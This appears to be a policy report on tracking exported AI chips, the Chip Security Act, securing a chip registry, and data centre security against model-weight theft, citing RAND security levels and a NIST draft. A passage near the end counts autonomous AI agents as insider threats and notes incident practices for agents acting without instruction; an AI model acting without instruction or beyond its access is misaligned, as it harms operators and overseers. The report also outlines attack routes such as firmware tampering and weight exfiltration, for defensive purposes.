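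The tool reportedly covers more than 100,000 GPUs, about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's worldwide count, which includes other makers' chips. Customers who installed the tool before Nvidia required it are unlikely to be smugglers, so these GPUs are probably low-risk. The new rule should reach some less willing customers, but it applies to neoclouds, while the servers in the Super Micro case allegedly went missing between a buyer's warehouse and a freight company. Fleet Intelligence would help there only if someone compared its readings with sales records and investigated why 10,000 chips had never sent any data.

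Public accounts of the arrangement omit other details besides penalties. Neither Martin nor TechRadar reports how the tool works out a chip's location, how often it does so, how long Nvidia keeps the results, or whether BIS will see all of them or only those it requests during an audit. The method matters most, because a timed reply to a landmark server is hard to fake, while an address that the customer types in is another record that would itself need checking.

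### The Chip Security Act

The case for making such checks compulsory rests on prosecutions and on estimates of how many chips have gone missing. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers brought 140,000 chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, into China in 2024. CSIS estimates that over a million Nvidia chips have passed through grey markets since October 2022. That figure measures something different, because it counts downgraded models, at least some of which, such as the H20, were designed for the Chinese market. Transformer cites a Financial Times investigation that traced $1 billion worth of chips to China in three months of 2025.

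The court cases are more specific, though most are still allegations. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* mentions a November 2025 indictment over shipments through Thailand and Malaysia, and a congressional report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek built its model with restricted Nvidia chips. Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*, an opinion piece, cites a March 2026 case involving 600 chips worth $170 million. That is about $283,000 a chip, nine times the price of an H100, so the 600 were probably servers.

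A seller's close relationship with a customer guarantees little about where its chips end up, as a case described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) shows. Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major Nvidia customer, faced allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China. US Commerce Department agents investigated it for months, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them and the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. On 23 November 2026, it added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed firms.

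The Chip Security Act has changed a good deal since Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025. The original bill, the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), would have required location verification on every covered chip within 180 days. Two months later, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) doubled the time allowed and listed audits and company certifications as acceptable checks. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a later version on 26 March 2026, by 42 votes to none according to *UNANIMOUS*, a press release from the office of Rep. Bill Huizenga, the House sponsor. The vote came a week after the indictment of Super Micro's co-founder, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). Huizenga then offered the June text as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

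| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House draft, July 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for checks | 180 days after enactment | One year | One year, with a study due after 210 days |
| Checks that count | Location verification by any feasible method | Audits, certification by US companies, timed signals, other ways to verify location | Audits, certification by US or other trusted companies, timed signals, other proof that a chip has not gone to a banned destination |
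| Reports to BIS | Licence holders must report credible information about a wrong location, a wrong user or tampering | The same duty | Commerce may require a report when a check cannot rule out diversion |
| Government record | Commerce may record each chip's location and end user, using data from licence holders | The same power | The same power, using data from anyone in the supply chain |

The June text leaves Commerce to decide whether companies must report suspected diversion. The Standard describes the bill as requiring chipmakers to do so, but that is closer to the 2025 text, which imposed a similar duty on licence holders. If Commerce does require reports, they would cover more than before. A company would have to report a chip that had stopped responding, after a reasonable time to fix the fault, whereas under the 2025 text it could have waited for credible information that something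 was wrong.

The text also still allows Commerce to keep a record of exported AI chips, which would be close to a registry. The record would include each chip's current end user, which a basic registry entry lacks. Commerce could demand the information it needs from designers, sellers, distributors and even the firms that guard the chips. But the text does not require Commerce to keep the record, and it exempts chips inside the United States.

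Commerce would have a lot of discretion over the checks too. The March text, as Rehman quotes it, required reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable". The June text changed this to "to the extent consistent with the recommendations" of Commerce's own study. Commerce could set different checks for different regions and companies, so it might accept a certificate from Microsoft in Japan and demand timed signals from a new neocloud in Thailand. It could also waive the requirements if, among other conditions, they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, but it would first have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

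The bill was not yet law on 4 December 2026. Eastland reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include it in the defence package. Congress has passed a defence package every year for half a century, but it still had to release and pass this one. Lawmakers circulated revised language in November, so the final text may differ in detail from June's, though people familiar with the talks told Eastland that the changes were minimal. If the June timetable survives and the president signs the package in December, Commerce would have to give Congress its study in July 2027 and issue a final rule by December 2027. Any stronger checks could come as late as the end of 2030.

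### Untested, unsafe or unwelcome?

Since at least July 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association has complained that chip tracking is untested. That month, it joined other industry groups in asking for a full technical review before any legislation. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that prototypes already run on H100 chips and that Nvidia itself has called software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop". It also considers the industry's argument circular, because companies that oppose deployment cannot fairly cite the lack of deployment as evidence that the technology won't work.

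Supporters have the stronger case on feasibility, especially now that Nvidia is imposing its own tool on customers. The objection that the system is untested still has some force, because a prototype with a cooperative owner does not show how the system performs against a smuggler who has physical control of the chips. Industry's objection that some data centres have no outside connection is now weak, since those sites could use audits or certification.

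The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a Washington group, worries more about the risks if the technology works. Manufacturers sell the same chips to American and allied customers, so an attacker who found a flaw in the location software might learn where sensitive government and military systems are, or disable them. The Center compares the plan with the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in government access. A year later, a researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw in that access system, and only one commercial phone used the chip.

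The comparison is weak in one respect, because the Clipper chip was meant to let officials read private messages, whereas a timed reply contains a signed number and no information about the chip's work. The Center's argument about kill switches, which let someone disable a chip remotely, was stronger because the 2025 Senate text required Commerce to study ways to modify the functionality of illicitly acquired chips. The June text drops that study and provides that nothing in it directs Commerce to require kill switches, physical changes to the hardware, or anything that would meaningfully undermine a chip's cybersecurity.

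The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls similar wording in an earlier version of the bill a prohibition, which overstates it. Such a clause does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, but it also does not forbid Commerce from requiring one under other powers, which the June text expressly preserves. The group also says location data would stay with companies unless they had a problem to report, which is hard to reconcile with Commerce's power to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user. Some security risk also remains, because any software that answers outside messages gives an attacker something to probe. The bill exempts chips in the United States, but they would carry the same software if Nvidia shipped one version everywhere.

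Critics also expect foreign customers to distrust chips that report their location to the US government. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged backdoors in its H20 chips, which Nvidia denied. CSIS thinks even friendly countries might look for suppliers that impose fewer conditions, and notes that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying the F-35 fighter, partly over American control of its software. Supporters answer that without location checks, the United States would have to restrict exports to whole regions, which would drive customers away faster.

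Commerce's new licence rules of November 2026 strengthen the supporters' case because they apply to whole countries, namely Brazil and four in Southeast Asia. Richard Rudometkin, who runs global sales at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois reseller with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the rules risked "vilifying an entire region" and delayed honest customers. He said his company would certainly install Fleet Intelligence if it helped those customers get approval, but nobody has promised that it will. The June text would only require Commerce to tell Congress whether it recommends looser controls for chips with security mechanisms.

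The usefulness of location checks also depends on export policy. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Transformer in 2025 that they make sense only while the US government wants to restrict China's access to chips. By May 2026, according to Lau and colleagues, the US Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, over six times the 140,000 that smugglers are thought to have brought into China in 2024. None of the approved chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted shipments of the H200, the most advanced model it was allowed to sell in China.

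CSIS would rather spend money on investigators than on hardware mandates, although the two work better together, since somebody has to follow up when a chip doesn't respond to a location check. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the March version would require ten more BIS employees and cost $12 million through 2031. They would write the rules, process licence applications, identify unlicensed exporters and prepare reports for Congress. The estimate includes no staff to visit data centres abroad, so if Commerce relies on inspections, it will need a larger budget or companies to carry them out.

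## Protecting the registry from theft and falsification

All of these checks rely on the registry, and a registry detailed enough to catch smugglers is also worth stealing. A rival state could use it to find targets, and a competitor could learn trade secrets from it. The registry's keeper can't solve this by leaving out the sensitive fields, because inspectors need the same addresses and owners' names that a spy would want.

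Security engineers judge a store of records by its confidentiality (only the right people can read it), its integrity (nobody can change it unnoticed) and its availability (it works when someone needs it). Improving one can weaken another. For example, a second copy in another city keeps the registry available after a fire but also gives thieves a second target.

### How government records have fared

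Confidentiality is the hardest to restore, because nobody can take back a copied list. The Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) shows how exposed such a list can be. Chemical plants used this system to tell the US government what dangerous substances they held and how they guarded them. It was run by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which advises the country on cyber defence. CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification* reports that an intruder got into a remote-access device on the system in January 2024, installed a webshell (a hidden program that runs commands sent over the web) and used it several times over two days.

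CSAT held plant addresses, the quantity and concentration of each chemical, and security plans that could list the types of fences, locks and alarms. It also held the names and birth dates of people whom plants had submitted for terrorism checks. CISA found no evidence that any data left the system. It had encrypted all the data and says the intruder's kind of access did not reach the keys, but it could not rule out that the intruder had seen some of the files.

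CISA was slow to tell the chemical plants. It spotted the intruder on 26 January, but its letter to them is dated 20 June, 146 days later (CISA, 2024). Journalists had reported the breach in March, according to The Record's *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities*. CISA had no authority to collect contact details for the people who had gone through terrorism checks, so it had to ask the plants to warn them. Not having those details delayed the warning, although collecting less data is usually good advice.

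Falsifying a registry can do more damage than stealing its data, because people go on trusting the altered record. In 2007 investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits US federal agencies for Congress, set up a sham company and obtained a genuine licence to buy a limited amount of radioactive material. They altered their copy to remove the limit, and two suppliers agreed to ship to them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had issued the licence, had the correct limit on file, but the suppliers relied on the copy. A chip registry would have the same weakness if sellers accepted a buyer's printout instead of looking up the entry.

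The best example of lost availability comes from BIS, the agency that would probably keep an American registry. On 13 July 2006, one of its most senior officials could not log in to his computer. According to *Statement for the Record* (Jarrell, 2007), the Commerce Department's testimony to Congress, staff found three infected computers that day, ten by 24 July and 33 by 18 August. One of them appeared to be preparing files to send out when staff isolated it.

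BIS cut off internet access in early September. The bureau's acting head called that access "a vulnerability that we cannot mitigate", according to CRN's *Chinese Hackers Hit Commerce Department*. By October the bureau was replacing hundreds of workstations, and its employees had gone more than a month without regular internet use (Sipress, 2006, *Computer System Under Attack*). An officer abroad who needed to look up a serial number that autumn might have had to wait.

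The Commerce Department told Congress it had no evidence that the intruders took anything from the Bureau of Industry and Security. This is weak reassurance, because the department searched eight months of firewall logs and still could not determine when the intruders had arrived. Infowarrior's *Cyberattacks at federal agencies draw House scrutiny* reports that Jarrell blamed faulty audit logs. The bureau held a lot of valuable information. Schneier's *Bureau of Industry and Security Hacked* noted at the time that makers of encryption hardware had to give the bureau detailed designs to get an export licence.

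Both agencies were reporting on their own failures, and there are probably other cases we don't know about. At the same U.S. House of Representatives hearing in 2007, GAO described an agency that had recorded more than 800 security incidents internally and reported none to the federal centre that collects such reports. Federal security has changed a lot since then, but the CSAT case suggests that a registry's designers should still expect an intruder to get in eventually.

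### Who should keep it?

A government agency is the obvious custodian because it can compel companies to report, compare one company's entries with another's, and check both against customs records. But it would hold all the data in one place, and the law may include few rules for protecting it. The House version of the Chip Security Act introduced in May 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), instructed Commerce to "prioritize confidentiality" only for security features it might require later, not for the record of exported chips it could keep. US export law already lets Commerce withhold licence data from the public, but this governs what officials disclose and does not protect the data from intruders.

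The chip maker could keep the registry instead, as Nvidia already does in part with Fleet Intelligence. The chip maker has most of the data and knows its own hardware. But it has a commercial interest in what the registry shows, and the registry would cover only its own chips. Google and Amazon design AI chips that compete with Nvidia's, so they are unlikely to want Nvidia to keep a list of theirs.

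An independent body would neither sell chips nor issue licences. That would help most where governments distrust each other, which is why several treaty proposals include one. But someone would have to create it, fund it and give it legal powers, and it too would hold all the records in one place.

Splitting the registry between companies and the state avoids storing all of it in one place. Companies keep the detailed records on their own systems, and the state holds short mathematical proofs that reveal nothing by themselves but can show whether the records were later changed. Scher and Thiergart describe a similar split for treaties, in which data centres keep registries of their chips' activity and an outside verifier checks them.

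| Custodian | What one successful break-in exposes | Who could falsify entries | What could make the records unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency | Every entry | Companies when they report, or a corrupt official later | An attack on one agency |
| Chip maker | Every entry for that maker's chips | The maker or its customers | The maker ends the service |
| Independent body | Every entry | Companies when they report, or corrupt staff later | Members stop paying or cooperating |
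| Split arrangement | One company's entries | The company, before it hands over its proof | The company closes or refuses to answer |

Like certification, the split arrangement suits large, stable companies better than short-lived distributors, whose detailed records would be lost when they close. It therefore makes sense for BIS to hold the sales records for exported chips, and for large, stable operators to keep their own detailed inventories and give the state only the proofs. BIS already sees much of the sales information in licence applications.

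### A proof without the list

The proof is a cryptographic commitment, which fixes what the company has written down without revealing it. It relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short string called a digest. The same text always gives the same digest, and changing one character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same digest under a good hash function such as SHA-256.

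Suppose a neocloud has a site with 16,000 chips.

1. On 1 March it writes one line for each chip, with the identifier, model, address and status.
2. It adds a long random number to each line and keeps these numbers secret. Serial numbers follow patterns, so without the random numbers an outsider could hash every plausible line and look for a match.
3. It hashes each line. It then joins the digests in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single digest remains. For 16,000 lines this takes 14 rounds.
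4. It publishes the final digest, which is 64 characters long, along with the date and the number of lines.
5. The inspector now picks 150 line numbers at random.
6. The company hands over those 150 lines with their random numbers. For each line it also supplies the 14 other digests that the inspector needs to repeat the calculation up to the final one.
7. The inspector repeats the calculation. If the result matches the published digest, the line was in the company's list on 1 March and nobody has changed it since.

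The inspector then goes to the site and has each of the 150 chips sign a random number. The state stores one short string and sees less than 1% of the inventory. Web browsers already use public logs built on the same principle to expose falsely issued website certificates, so the method can handle very large lists.

The commitment is useful because the company must publish the digest before it knows which chips the inspector will choose. Otherwise, a company with missing chips could wait for the choice and then mark any missing chip in the sample as "under repair". This order gives the inspector the same odds of finding a gap as an open list would.

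A commitment cannot prove that the first entry was true or that the list is complete. If the company lied on 1 March, the digest preserves the lie, and only the visit can expose it. A company that leaves 500 chips off its list will pass every check that starts from the list, so the inspector should also pick some machines on the floor and ask for their lines. If the list is sorted by identifier, the company can't plausibly claim to have mislaid a line, because it has to produce either that line or the two neighbouring lines it would fall between.

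Two companies could also list the same chip. A government with both inventories would notice, but it could not tell from the digests alone, because the secret random numbers make them look unrelated. The chip maker's sales records could help settle who has the chip. If a company destroys its list, the digest is useless. A regulator could guard against this by making the company deposit an encrypted copy with a third party, which would release it only on a court order.

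### Nuclear material and radioactive sources

Governments have kept confidential lists of things more dangerous than chips for decades. To check that countries do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) collects records of how much material each facility holds. Its standard safeguards agreement requires it to request only the information it needs, share details only with staff who need them, and publish summaries only when the countries concerned agree. If a country considers a facility's design especially sensitive, IAEA inspectors can study the documents in that country instead of taking copies to Vienna. The split arrangement would apply the same idea to chip inventories.

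These rules have lasted since the 1970s, and countries that deeply distrust each other still hand over the data. The rules have not prevented every leak. In 2012, hackers published the contact details of more than a hundred experts who had worked with the IAEA. They had taken the details from an old server that the agency said it had already shut down.

The US National Source Tracking System is closer to a chip registry because it tracks individual objects by serial number. It covers the more dangerous radioactive sources used in hospitals and industry. Licence holders must report each manufacture, transfer, receipt, disassembly or disposal by the end of the next working day, and they check their inventory against the system's records once a year. They can see only their own sources, and the public can't see any entries. Next-day reporting would prevent most of the late paperwork that a chip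 registry would accumulate with a 90-day update cycle.

The source tracking system's threshold has been its weak point. In 2016 GAO reported that its investigators had again used a sham company and an altered licence, this time to arrange two purchases that were each too small to be tracked but together would have crossed the threshold. A chip registry that exempts small purchases would be open to the same trick, which would be harder to spot among millions of chips than among the tens of thousands of objects in the source tracking system.

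### Should the public see site-level data?

The precedents of radioactive sources and nuclear material suggest that the public should see nothing about individual sites. The European Union tried this with data centres, which has led to a legal fight. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), operators of data centres whose computers draw at least 500 kW must report every year to a European database. The smallest of these sites could power about 390 H100s, though most sites contain other machines.

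Operators report each data centre's name, owner, operator, municipality, floor area and energy use, and how much backup its power and cooling systems have. The Commission can see all the data, and each national government can see the data for its own territory. The public can see only national and EU totals. Article 5 makes all information about individual data centres confidential, on the ground that it affects the operators' commercial interests.

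Schmidt and Joyner (2026), in *How Big Tech Lobbied the EU to Hide Data Centers' Environmental Toll*, found that Microsoft and the trade group DigitalEurope had each proposed that clause as a new article in early 2024, and that the Commission adopted it almost word for word. Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause might breach the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives the public a right to environmental information.

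Reporters for Lighthouse Reports' *Data Centre Silence* (2026) asked all 27 member states for the data and met what they call a wall of silence. In September 2026 Lighthouse Reports filed a complaint with the convention's compliance committee, which was due to decide in November whether to admit it, according to topontiki.gr's *Η ΕΕ κατηγορείται ότι αποκρύπτει τις περιβαλλοντικές επιπτώσεις των data centers* (2026). Few operators publish the data voluntarily. Hale's *Most data centers are still refusing to say how much water* (2026) reports that only about a quarter of 186 large Dutch data centres had published their figures.

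The clause is too broad, because the fields carry very different risks. Neighbours have an obvious interest in a site's water and electricity use. The security cost of publishing those figures is small but not zero, since annual electricity use sets a ceiling on the number of chips. Suppose a site used 87,600 megawatt-hours in a year:

87,600 MWh ÷ 8,760 hours = 10 MW

It therefore ran fewer than 8,000 H100s at full power. A foreign intelligence service could get a similar estimate from the cooling equipment on the roof. Details of the backup arrangements are more sensitive, because a saboteur could use them to find sites that would stop if a single cable or pump failed, and they are of little use to anyone worried about the local water supply.

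The Commission has since moved towards this kind of distinction. On 21 September 2026 it proposed a rating scheme for data centres, according to ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026) reports that the European Parliament and the Council had two months to examine it and data centres should display their first labels in 2027.

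The spring draft described in Mondaq's *Data Centres* would make the labels public. They would show renewable energy use and efficiency ratios for power and water. The power ratio divides a site's total energy by the energy that reaches its computers, so a small site and a huge one can have the same score. Such a label reveals little about chips, but villagers also can't learn from it how much water the site uses.

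The best public version of a chip registry would be national totals by chip model, published after a delay of a few months. Environmental law gives the public a claim to energy and water figures, which can come from a data centre database, but not to chip serial numbers.

### Does a registry create more risk than it removes?

Some critics oppose building a registry at all. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, warned that the Chip Security Act risked "doing more harm than good". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that software-based location checks introduce no new hardware vulnerabilities. Even if that is right, it doesn't address what happens to a registry that stores everyone's location results. The case against such a registry has four premises.

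A registry would gather information that is now scattered. Epoch AI's search, for example, could not place most frontier chips in a particular building. Recording less detail would reduce what a thief could learn from the registry. Officials who add up totals need to know only a site's municipality, which is the level of detail the EU database uses. Only an inspector about to visit a site needs its street address. The registry could keep addresses in a separate system and release them one site at a time.

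The critics assume that someone will break in, and the CSAT and BIS cases support them, so the registry's designers should focus on limiting how much an intruder could take. If each login can open at most 500 entries a day, copying two million entries through one stolen login would take 4,000 days, or about eleven years. This limit doesn't stop an intruder who reaches the database directly, so the keeper should also encrypt the entries and store the keys elsewhere, as CISA says it did. BIS separated its export control systems from the internet after 2006, and a registry should be separated from the start. The registry also needs a log of every search, stored where an intruder in the registry can't edit it. Otherwise its keeper may be unsure when intruders got in, as Commerce was.

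The next premise is that the damage would be permanent, because an owner can't move a data centre once its location has been stolen. Prompt notice helps a little, because an owner who hears within days can add guards or move the most sensitive machines. European data protection law gives organisations 72 hours to tell regulators about most breaches of personal data, and a registry could adopt the same limit for telling owners.

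Setting deletion dates for records would also limit the damage from a breach. CSAT held records of people screened for terrorist ties going back to December 2015. Congress let the programme's legal authority lapse in July 2023, but the files were still there when an intruder got in six months later. Investigators need some history to trace a diverted chip, so a registry could keep each chip's entry for five years after its confirmed destruction, matching the five years for which American exporters must keep their own records. The critics are right about the addresses of sites still in use, which this rule would not protect.

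A registry would help investigators even if smugglers did not register honestly, because unregistered chips would widen the gap between what makers shipped and what owners registered. This weakens the objection that smugglers' dishonesty makes the benefits too small to justify the risk. The size of the benefit depends on which chips the registry covers. For exported chips it is considerable, and a thief would mostly learn about commercial sites abroad. An export control registry should leave out chips inside the United States, because including them would help investigators very little and would give a thief the most valuable information about where chips are. A treaty registry would have to include those chips, because the other side would want them counted. In that case the split arrangement is much safer, at least for large operators that can be trusted to keep their lists.

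## What data centre security covers and who is responsible for each part

An inspector can use a registry to find the building where a chip should be, but somebody still has to protect the chip from thieves, spies and saboteurs. If Microsoft runs its own model on its own chips in its own building, Microsoft is responsible for nearly all of that protection. At many other sites, several companies share the responsibility and know little about each other's security.

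Suppose a property company owns a building and its power and cooling systems, a neocloud owns the chips inside, and an AI developer rents the chips to run its model. No single company controls all seven layers of the site.

| Layer | Main threat | Usual defence | In charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site and building | Intruders | Fences, guards, cameras, controlled doors | Property company |
| Power and cooling controls | Sabotage through the computers that run pumps and switches | A separate network, little remote access | Property company and its contractors |
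| Staff | An insider who steals or damages something | Background checks, limited access, two-person rules | Each company, for its own people |
| Hardware supply | Tampered parts | Trusted suppliers, inspection, tests | Neocloud and its suppliers |
| Network | Interception, or a break-in over the internet | Encryption, few outside connections, monitoring | Neocloud and its telecoms provider |
| Computing environment | One customer breaking into another's work | Barriers between customers, activity logs | Neocloud |
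| Tenants and their models | Theft of the model | Encryption, very few people with access | AI developer |

### How attackers get in

The weak point of a building is often the door, because an intruder can follow an employee in. Secure sites use a mantrap, a small room with two doors that never open at the same time. Mantraps work against thieves and protesters but not against drones. Defending against drones is the responsibility of armed forces.

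Computers control a data centre's valves, pumps and generators. Engineers call these systems operational technology. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists attacks on them among the ways to shut down an AI service. An attacker can do this without touching a server. An article in CyberScoop warns that such attacks could also spread beyond one site and threaten the power grid.

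An insider already has access, so the defence has to limit what one person can do alone. RAND, a US research organisation, interviewed 32 experts for its report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). They disagreed on much but generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk. Each company checks only its own staff, so the neocloud may not know who repairs the chillers. Guo and Tomlinson also count autonomous AI agents as insiders. In October 2026 three US agencies issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which agents act without instruction, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

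Tampered hardware is hard to clean. Every server has a baseboard management controller, a small processor that lets administrators restart and reconfigure the machine remotely, independently of its main software. An attacker who controls it can alter the firmware, the software built into the hardware. Malicious firmware can survive reinstalling all the other software and even replacing the disk. A neocloud that buys used servers and wipes them may therefore still have the attacker's code. A chip registry would help a little by showing the neocloud who owned the chips before.

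The network layer extends beyond a single site when a training run uses several data centres. Microsoft connects data centres with its own fibre-optic cables for this purpose, and an attacker may try to intercept the traffic between them. Within a site, customers may share a single chip. If the neocloud doesn't clear the chip's memory between jobs, the next customer may be able to read data left by the previous one.

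A model is mostly a very large file of weights, the numbers it learned in training, and a thief can copy that file. In an attack called distillation, a customer sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains a cheaper imitation on the answers. Guards can't stop this, and firewalls don't help much because each question looks like normal use, so somebody has to look for suspicious patterns across many questions. The developer knows best what normal use looks like, but Guo and Tomlinson expect the data centre that hosts the model to look for these attacks too.

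RAND lists 38 ways to steal AI model weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover, and warns that strong defences against one kind of attack don't make up for gaps elsewhere. One of the cheaper methods uses a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

### Three companies at one site

Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "trust dilemma" at shared sites. Users want to keep their data private, the model's owner wants to protect the weights, and the operator has to protect the site from customers who might attack it. Guo and Tomlinson treat the operator as a single party, but a colocation building has at least two operators, the property company and the neocloud, which makes the dilemma worse.

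The developer has a contract with the neocloud, and the neocloud has a lease from the property company, but the developer may have no contract with the property company. If the guards are careless, the developer's model could be stolen, yet the developer can only complain to the neocloud, whose lease may not include useful terms about guards.

Confidential computing removes part of this dependence. The developer first requests an attestation from the chip to check that it is genuine and runs approved software. The developer then encrypts the model and sends it to the chip, which decrypts it only inside a protected area that the neocloud's administrators can't read.

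With confidential computing, the developer has to trust the chip maker more and the neocloud less, but it still relies on the property company for physical security. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) note in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* that commercial designs for confidential computing do not claim to withstand physical attacks on the hardware. They add that part of the protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on the server's ordinary processor. Someone who gets into the room with the right equipment might therefore get around that protection. Encryption also does not prevent a loss of cooling.

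One advantage of separate owners is that a neocloud employee who wants to steal a server has to get it past guards who work for another company. An inspector can also compare the property company's door records with the neocloud's inventory. At a site with one owner, the same manager might control both sets of records.

### RAND's five security levels

The protection a site needs depends on who might attack it. RAND's report defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers each should stop. For each level, it gives a benchmark, which lists the measures experts thought necessary.

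| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what the benchmark adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, extra login checks, software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Guarded data centres, weights kept on servers only, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying harder, an insider threat programme, supply chain checks |
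| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Confidential computing, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

RAND says the first four levels are "likely" to stop the attackers in question, but for SL5 it claims only that one "could plausibly" say so. The benchmarks also require two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, and two locks that open with the same manager's pass count as one layer.

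SL3 is the first level relevant to most of the threats in this section. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. At SL3, the organisation monitors its whole supply chain, which RAND says includes air conditioners.

The hardware limit at SL4 exploits the size of the file. Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, and the only connection out of the room can carry 1 megabyte per second:

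2,000,000 MB ÷ 1 MB/s = 2,000,000 s ≈ 23 days

A thief would have to use the whole connection for more than three weeks. That gives the security team time to notice, but only if it is actively monitoring, since RAND reports that most advanced intruders go undetected for years. RAND's experts disagreed about such limits. Some thought them incredibly useful and cheap in practice, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive to legitimate work.

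The scale has a narrower purpose than its name suggests, because RAND considered only the theft of weights and left out sabotage, outages and the theft of chips. The scale doesn't apply to a warehouse of spare GPUs, for example, because the warehouse contains no weights, even though smugglers might want to steal the GPUs.

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, has since built on the scale. By 2028 or 2029, it wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. Thiergart and colleagues wrote its first draft standard in March 2026, concentrating on whatever takes years to prepare, such as buildings and chip designs, because nobody can add a shielded room to a finished data centre at short notice.

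Their design keeps the weights in enclaves inside a network with no internet connection, where only tested and cryptographically signed software can run. The rooms have no windows, and shielding stops spies from reading the faint radio signals that computers give off. Two cleared people must be present at all times, and one of them must escort any visiting repairer. Where cables join two sites, the traffic goes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one product doesn't expose it. The draft also limits how fast data can leave an enclave, which the group admits might make it impossible to train one model across distant sites.

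A later RAND report extends the scheme by defining five levels for protecting algorithmic insights, the know-how behind AI progress, which is much harder to contain because people carry it in their heads. The agenda of a July 2026 workshop, published by NIST (2026), lists a talk on a RAND standard for SL3 and another on adapting the US government's rules for secret facilities to AI data centres. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's 2024 report, calls for a national effort to reach the top level. Nevo also warns that AI will make less well-resourced attackers more capable. If so, a site that is safe from criminals today may need a higher security level to stay safe from them.

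### Why the top levels assume help from the state

RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. Thiergart and colleagues describe the opponent as an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years, with a budget of up to $1 billion and access that a state has built up over decades.

A company would have trouble even finding out what to defend against. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A company's engineers can learn from published attacks, but they depend on intelligence services to warn them about the rest.

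Vetting staff is another problem, because employers can't search police and intelligence files. Thiergart and colleagues propose five grades of private clearance, with closer checks and monitoring at each grade. They call this the closest companies can feasibly get to government clearances, but leave open whether it is enough. Under their draft, the company's own chief security officer or site security manager would also approve the building. This is convenient, but it means nobody outside the company has to agree that the building is secure.

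Not all the experts accepted that SL5 needs so much. Some told RAND that the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, which would mean companies could manage alone. Others said that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. If they are right, even state help would not protect companies from those states. RAND's position between the two is reasonable, but it rests on expert judgement about attacks that are mostly secret.

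### The NIST draft of July 2026

In NIST's draft SP 800-239, Guo and Tomlinson build on the agency's earlier work on supercomputers and divide an AI data centre's computing environment into four zones. A customer's question arrives in the access zone, where a gateway checks it and passes it on. Chips in the computing zone run the model to produce an answer, using data from the storage zone. Administrators operate and monitor all of this from the management zone.

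The gaps appear where an AI data centre differs from a supercomputer. A supercomputer serves a fairly small group of scientists, whereas an AI data centre may take questions from the public and fetch documents from outside, so attackers have many more ways to reach it. Guo and Tomlinson say that hardware at such large sites fails daily, sometimes hourly, and that a single failure can stop a training run of several weeks. Some faulty chips keep running but give wrong results, which can spoil a model without anyone noticing. These faults must sometimes make sabotage hard to recognise.

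Guo and Tomlinson make general recommendations. They want operators to log questions and answers at the gateway, watch for unusual access to data and models, and make every user and device prove its identity continually, including those already inside. They recommend confidential computing and a hardware root of trust, a tamper-resistant component that checks a server's software before it runs. They say a person should approve critical actions, such as putting a new model into service. Operators should save work regularly so that it can resume after a fault, and design security and ways to verify it into the site from the start.

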